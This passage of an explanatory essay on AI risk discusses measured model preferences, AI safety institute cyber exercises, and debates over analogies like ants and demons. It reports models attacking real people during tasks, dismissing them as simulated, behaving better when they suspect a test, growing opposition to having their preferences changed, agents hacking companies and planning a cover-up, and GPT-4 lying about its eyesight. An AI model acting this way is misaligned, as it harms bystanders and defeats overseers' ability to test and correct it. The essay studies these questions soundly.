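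These preferences are disturbing, but they aren't indifference, because GPT-4o gave everyone's lives some weight, even though it gave some people's lives much more than others'. The shape of the curve may matter as much as the ratio. The curve adds the same value each time the number of lives doubles, so going from one life to two counts as much as going from four billion to eight billion. An AI that really valued lives this way would care about saving a few people but very little about whether billions more survived. However, the curve was fitted to answers about smaller numbers and may not hold for such large ones.

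A model's answers may also be a poor guide to its actions. Mazeika and colleagues say their main method measures stated preferences rather than what a model does when something is at stake. They found that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if someone asks it outright. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time, but the models were still only answering questions. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would hurt a real person and then carry it out, so a model might likewise value human life in a questionnaire and ignore it during a task.

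### Models that suspect a test

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios that researchers invented, and models increasingly recognize them as invented. This can distort the results in either direction. A model may attack someone it takes to be imaginary when it would have spared a real person, or it may behave better than usual because it takes the scenario to be a test of its character.

The first problem is worst for GPT-6 Astra. In 89 per cent of its runs in the 100 exercises, it stated in its reasoning that its results were fabricated. They were, so its 32 per cent rate of attack may overstate what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. Mythos 5 rarely said that its results were fabricated, though it often questioned in its reasoning whether the websites it was using were real.

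The second problem is that newer Claude models may have attacked less because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the later models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or suspicion explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit it to training.

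Suppose a model suspected a test in 95 per cent of its runs and attacked no one in 300 runs. If suspicion alone was enough to stop it from attacking, only the 15 runs in which it suspected nothing would be informative. A model that attacked in a tenth of such runs would still have about a 21 per cent chance of attacking in none of the 15, so the perfect record would be much weaker evidence than it looked.

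Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because a model may not write down its suspicions. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes, even when neither the model nor the prompt mentioned one. They also found that models sometimes treated a grader's preference as a trap when the instructions described it. This was one reason the researchers trained the belief into the model beforehand, though they warn that more capable models might notice this training too.

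A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse everything it does there. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called real people simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal use, where the work was real. They therefore recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing is real. Although harming a simulated person isn't cruel, a model that too readily decides people are simulated is dangerous because it may harm real ones.

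### From present models to a superintelligence

AISI's results all come from cybersecurity exercises, where the goal is to break into computer systems. A model working in a hospital or a bank might be more careful of people. Anthropic has said that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But neither the incident nor the replays can show how far these failures extend beyond cybersecurity.

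The incident does fit the ant comparison, in that a capable system pursued a task against the interests of someone who happened to be in its way, with no sign that it wished them harm. But the gap in power was far smaller than the one between engineers and ants, since the developer was able to reject the code and AISI could stop the test.

Greater capability could make such behaviour worse even if a model's attitude to people stayed the same. In AISI's 100 exercises, the rate of attack rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles had been holding the weaker models back. If a model attacks whenever it can, and it can in one exercise out of 20, its rate will be 5 per cent. If its successor can attack in 12 out of 20, the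 rate will rise to 60 per cent with no change in *w*. A superintelligence would meet very few practical obstacles.

Rules might restrain an indifferent superintelligence for longer, as the order not to attack restrained Mythos 5 in most runs. But the people writing them would have to foresee what a superintelligence might do, which Conitzer's ants failed to do. A system that gave weight to people's interests could avoid harms that no rule mentioned.

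Mazeika and colleagues found mixed trends in models' stated preferences. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to having their own preferences changed, as one would expect from Bostrom's account of instrumental goals. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes. If this trend extended to models' actions, developers would need to get the weights right early, because a later system might try to keep whatever weights it had.

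## Whether analogies count as evidence, and what they do to audiences

Nobody can run AISI's exercises on a superintelligence, so people often describe one using analogies to ants, demons and aliens. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to grow up inside human society, argued in 2024 that people should mostly stop using such analogies. He objected to treating them as a reason to think AI would behave that way, and he thought they brought in many details that nobody had argued for. He accepted analogies used to explain a new idea or help someone picture it.

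### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

Barnett listed ten analogies for AI by well-known people, including Hinton's comparison to nuclear weapons and Carlsmith's to an engineered virus. He paid most attention to one by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had said on a podcast that training an AI was like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you treated it. Barnett asked why she hadn't picked a golden retriever. He thought the chimpanzee analogy showed that a carefully trained AI could turn out badly, but gave listeners no reason to expect that it would.

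Suppose people hand-rear 20 kinds of animal, four of which sometimes maim their owners. If you pick one kind at random and it is dangerous, you learn something about how common dangerous kinds are. If you search the list for a dangerous kind, you will find one whether there are four or nineteen, so you learn only that there is at least one.

Barnett made the same complaint about comparisons with evolution, such as Soares's example of our evolved taste for sugar. One could equally compare training an AI with what a child learns while growing up. Barnett cited Quintin Pope, who argues that each person learns throughout life. On this view, a Stone Age hunter and a modern office worker are more like two systems trained on different data than one system that evolution trained in one environment and that failed in another. Pope's objection works better for habits than for tastes, since babies like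 sugar before anyone teaches them to.

Barnett allowed a third use for analogies, besides explaining an idea and helping people picture it. An analogy can be one of a class of similar cases used to estimate a base rate, which is how often something happens in such cases. This can provide evidence, but he thought the evidence was weak unless somebody had looked for all the relevant cases, not just those that suited the argument.

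### Mattresses, maps and ballpoint pens

Several readers defended analogies. One argued that Barnett's own forecast, which he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, also rested on intuition, and that he had shown less of his reasoning than someone who offers an analogy. Barnett had presented the forecast as a picture, not an argument, but the reader had a point, because anyone who extrapolates has to choose a trend. In 2024, chatbots were becoming both more helpful and better at pursuing goals on their own, and those two trends suggest different futures.

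Another reader thought it was a mistake to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a pet, because an analogy only has to be accurate on the point the speaker is making. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and someone had recently compared language models to mattresses. Irrelevant differences don't refute these comparisons. Hawking's anthill analogy does well by this standard, because he wanted to show that someone can destroy a thing without hating it, and an engineer can destroy an anthill without hating the ants.

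Listeners may take more from a comparison than the speaker meant. One reader preferred aliens to today's chatbots as a model for future AI, arguing that everyone knows they know nothing about aliens, so the comparison shouldn't make anyone overconfident. Barnett replied that the word "aliens" brought something quite specific to his mind, including a Hollywood species bent on extermination. Neither had evidence about what other people think of when they hear the word.

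An analogy can also change the subject. When Yudkowsky used Bernard Arnault's fortune to explain why an AI wouldn't spare Earth a little sunlight, some readers discussed Arnault's donations instead.

One reader suggested offering analogies in pairs and explaining which is closer to AI. Someone who tells the flooded anthill story could add that Tesla had to move the ants at Grünheide, then explain why he expects an AI to act like the builder who flooded the anthill rather than like Tesla. He would have to mention that other people had the power to object to Tesla, which the anthill story leaves out. But pairs take longer to explain, and much of the anthill story's appeal is that it fits into two sentences.

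Comparisons that make AI sound harmless need the same checking. On the podcast with Cotra, the host, Rob Wiblin, guessed that people who weren't worried had in mind something like a toaster, or at least a tool. Cotra suggested Google Maps, but said that engineers had decided what it should do and written the code for that, whereas nobody writes an AI's behaviour this way. Barnett agreed that Google Maps was a bad analogy, but thought that few well-informed optimists relied on it. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has mocked critics of AI by imagining people who want to ban the ballpoint pen because somebody might write propaganda with it. A pen does nothing until someone picks it up, so the comparison makes a fair point about misuse but doesn't apply to agents that break into websites.

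### Counting cases instead of choosing them

Researchers could build a fair class of cases by defining it by a feature that anyone can check without knowing how each case turned out. They would also decide in advance what counts as a bad outcome, then list every case or draw a random sample. For an indifferent superintelligence, an obvious class is pairs in which one party could destroy the other at little risk to itself.

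Humans form thousands of such pairs with other mammal species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists a little over 80 mammal species as extinct since 1500, out of roughly 6,000, and classes about a quarter as threatened. The rate of bad outcomes is therefore a little over 1 per cent in five centuries if only extinction counts, and about 25 per cent if serious danger of extinction counts too. Measuring mammals by total weight instead of number of species would change the result again, because livestock far outweigh wild mammals.

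Pairs of human societies are no easier to count. Monaco and San Marino have survived for centuries beside countries that could overrun them in a day, while Native Americans lost most of their land to the United States. One could also count only cases where the weaker party made the stronger one, since people are making AI. Elderly parents and their grown children are one such case, and most grown children don't rob their parents even when they could.

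One of Barnett's readers used the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side keeps proposing a reference class that favours its own conclusion. The reader thought a class was good only to the extent that nobody disputed it, and people would dispute all of these. In all of them, though, the weaker party loses land or freedom more often than it disappears. That fits Bostrom's and Russell's worry about gorillas better than it fits predictions of extinction. But the stronger party is human in every pair, so this pattern may reflect human sympathy, or the human need for breathable air, more than the effects of power.

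Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) draws on past predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, a reference class that favours the sceptics. People expected overpopulation to bring mass starvation and resource wars, but civilisation survived. The article grants that one should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. The record is also less reassuring about extinction than it looks, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it. If ten inventions had each carried a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have survived all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and the survivors would have seen only false alarms. Famine and war would have left witnesses, however, so those failed predictions do count against predictions of collapse.

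People who fear superintelligence often respond to such records by saying AI is different. They may be right, since AI could do mental work that electricity and television never could. But if AI is so different that the history of technology doesn't apply to it, it is hard to see why the history of humans and ants should.

### What the public compares AI with

Writers on AI risk use ants and demons far more than the public seems to. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They discarded some answers, including those that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left about 11,800. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

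The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine at 9 per cent. Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers together made up 4 per cent. Gods made up 1 per cent, as did figures from folklore, which ranged from fairy godmothers to the devil. No group consisted of aliens or ants. The question may partly explain the absence of ants, because it asked what AI is like, and in the anthill story the ants stand for people.

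The respondents' metaphors were also friendlier than Musk's demon. Those who chose a genie mostly focused on what it could do for them, and "thief" was the only group with a negative average score for warmth. Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 per cent. The metaphors also became warmer but implied slightly less competence.

Age, gender, race, use of AI tools and survey date explained 12 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI. When Cheng and colleagues added people's metaphors for AI and what these implied about its warmth, competence and likeness to humans, the figure rose to 21 per cent. This doesn't show that metaphors change anyone's mind, because someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend.

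In a 2023 review of AI metaphors and policy, Matthijs Maas of the Legal Priorities Project listed 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon. He warned that careless analogies, especially ones people have got used to, could lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws. Legislators may look to arms control if they think of AI as a weapon, or to safety standards and lawsuits if they think of it as a product. The review explains how metaphors might influence policy but doesn't test experimentally whether they do.

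### Beasts, viruses and doomsday texts

In the best-known experiments on metaphor and policy, published in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting the city. In the first experiment, about three-quarters of those who read about the beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about the virus. Most of the rest proposed social reform. Few participants mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

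Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the study in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no such effect in four experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted, so the original policy options no longer distinguished well between people. They found an effect again with new materials. Because the effect appears only under some conditions, these studies are weak evidence for claims about how Musk's demon metaphor affects voters.

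Experiments on AI have mostly tested wording or subject matter. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI and questioned them before and after. One version said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another said this of "the mechanisms behind them". They also wrote similar pairs of texts about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They analysed answers from 815 people, including a separate group of 97 who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

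The human-sounding language made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both kinds of technology, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The answers on testing were about 37 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. But the results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to the ant and demon comparisons.

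One of the catastrophe articles used an analogy, comparing AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but it also made many other claims, so nobody could tell which of them had changed readers' views. Hou and colleagues also tested only a single session, and they note that language people see every day for years might have more effect.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would move people to act, such as by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them four at a time to 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Because people only compared messages with each other, the survey doesn't show whether warnings about existential risk have an effect on their own. It also took place in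 October 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026 gave the public something more concrete to worry about.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people struggle with extinction because nothing in their lives resembles it. Comparisons with ants may not solve this, because nearly everyone has trodden on an ant but knows the encounter only from the human's side. Someone who remembers treading on ants without caring will find it easy to believe that a powerful being could do the same to humans, but may still not feel personally threatened.

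None of these studies isolates the effect of the ant or demon image. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same warning about AI, with the anthill in only one version. They would need to ask separately whether an AI could destroy people without hating them and whether it probably would. If the anthill led more people to say yes only to the first question, it would have the effect Hawking wanted. If more people also said yes to the second, Barnett's complaint about false detail would have some experimental support.

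### Whether frightening images distract people

Some critics worry mainly that such images distract people from other harms. In September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for slower AI development, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for keeping AI out of classrooms were both growing. She argued that talk of extinction was convenient for the executives whether or not they believed it, because it let them avoid addressing harms that people already knew about. However, AI agents had also been breaking into other organisations' computers that summer, which gave the executives another reason to speak up then.

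Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening stories about AI distract ordinary readers from its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, another saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

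In the first and third experiments, the headlines about destruction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group of the third experiment thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about destruction seemed distracted from present harms, rating their impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

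This is good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry, which goes to whichever danger came up last. It is much weaker evidence about governments and newspapers. A person can rate two dangers as more serious at the same time, but a parliamentary committee that spends its morning on superintelligence can't use that time for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, makes a similar distinction, leaving open how such stories affect political agendas, research funding and regulation.

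Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the charge at that level. It grants that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and discrimination, but points out that its most forceful obligations fell on developers of very large models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the same order as evidence that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms, since it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither source can settle the matter by showing whether the order would have been tougher on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

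Swoboda and colleagues also note that in 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might help with present harms but do little about extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the researchers behind the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. He is therefore not a neutral judge of this dispute, though the California bills are a matter of public record.

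Stories can also draw attention away from other questions without anyone intending it. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an arts and humanities scholar said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contained "wonderful stories" that made dangerous AI easy to talk about, but that this didn't mean the greatest risk lay there. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme predictions, hopeful or gloomy, make AI harder to govern.

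In *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, Farrell argues that every metaphor discards information, and that the "machine god" metaphor leaves people asking only whether the god will be good or evil. He thinks it very unlikely that high intelligence requires strong intentions of its own, or that present methods lead to superintelligence. He compares AI with markets and libraries, but doesn't ask everyone to adopt that comparison. He wants the debate to include several ways of describing AI at once, which is close to the suggestion that analogies should come in pairs.

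### Stories about their tellers

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI systems that want to survive and manipulate people reveal more about the tellers than about language models. Its first example is a story that Harari told on *The Daily Show* in 2024, which made the audience gasp. In his account, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, so it hired a person through TaskRabbit and claimed to have impaired vision.

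Quanta Magazine calls Harari's story about GPT-4 "wildly misleading". Researchers testing the model had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, so Harari's version made GPT-4 sound far more independent than it was. GPT-4 did come up with the lie about its eyesight, however, so the corrected story loses much of its force, but not all of it. A story can also reveal its teller's fears and still be right about the world, just as someone who is afraid of burglars can hear a real one.

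By September 2026, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* had reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the website of the AI company Hugging Face and planned a cover-up. It argued that one such incident probably meant there were others, just as a cockroach in the kitchen is rarely alone. This analogy is more useful as evidence than the anthill because anyone can check its prediction without waiting for a superintelligence. After OpenAI's first report, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one case. But the article appeared after those disclosures, so its author already knew about the other incidents when choosing the comparison.
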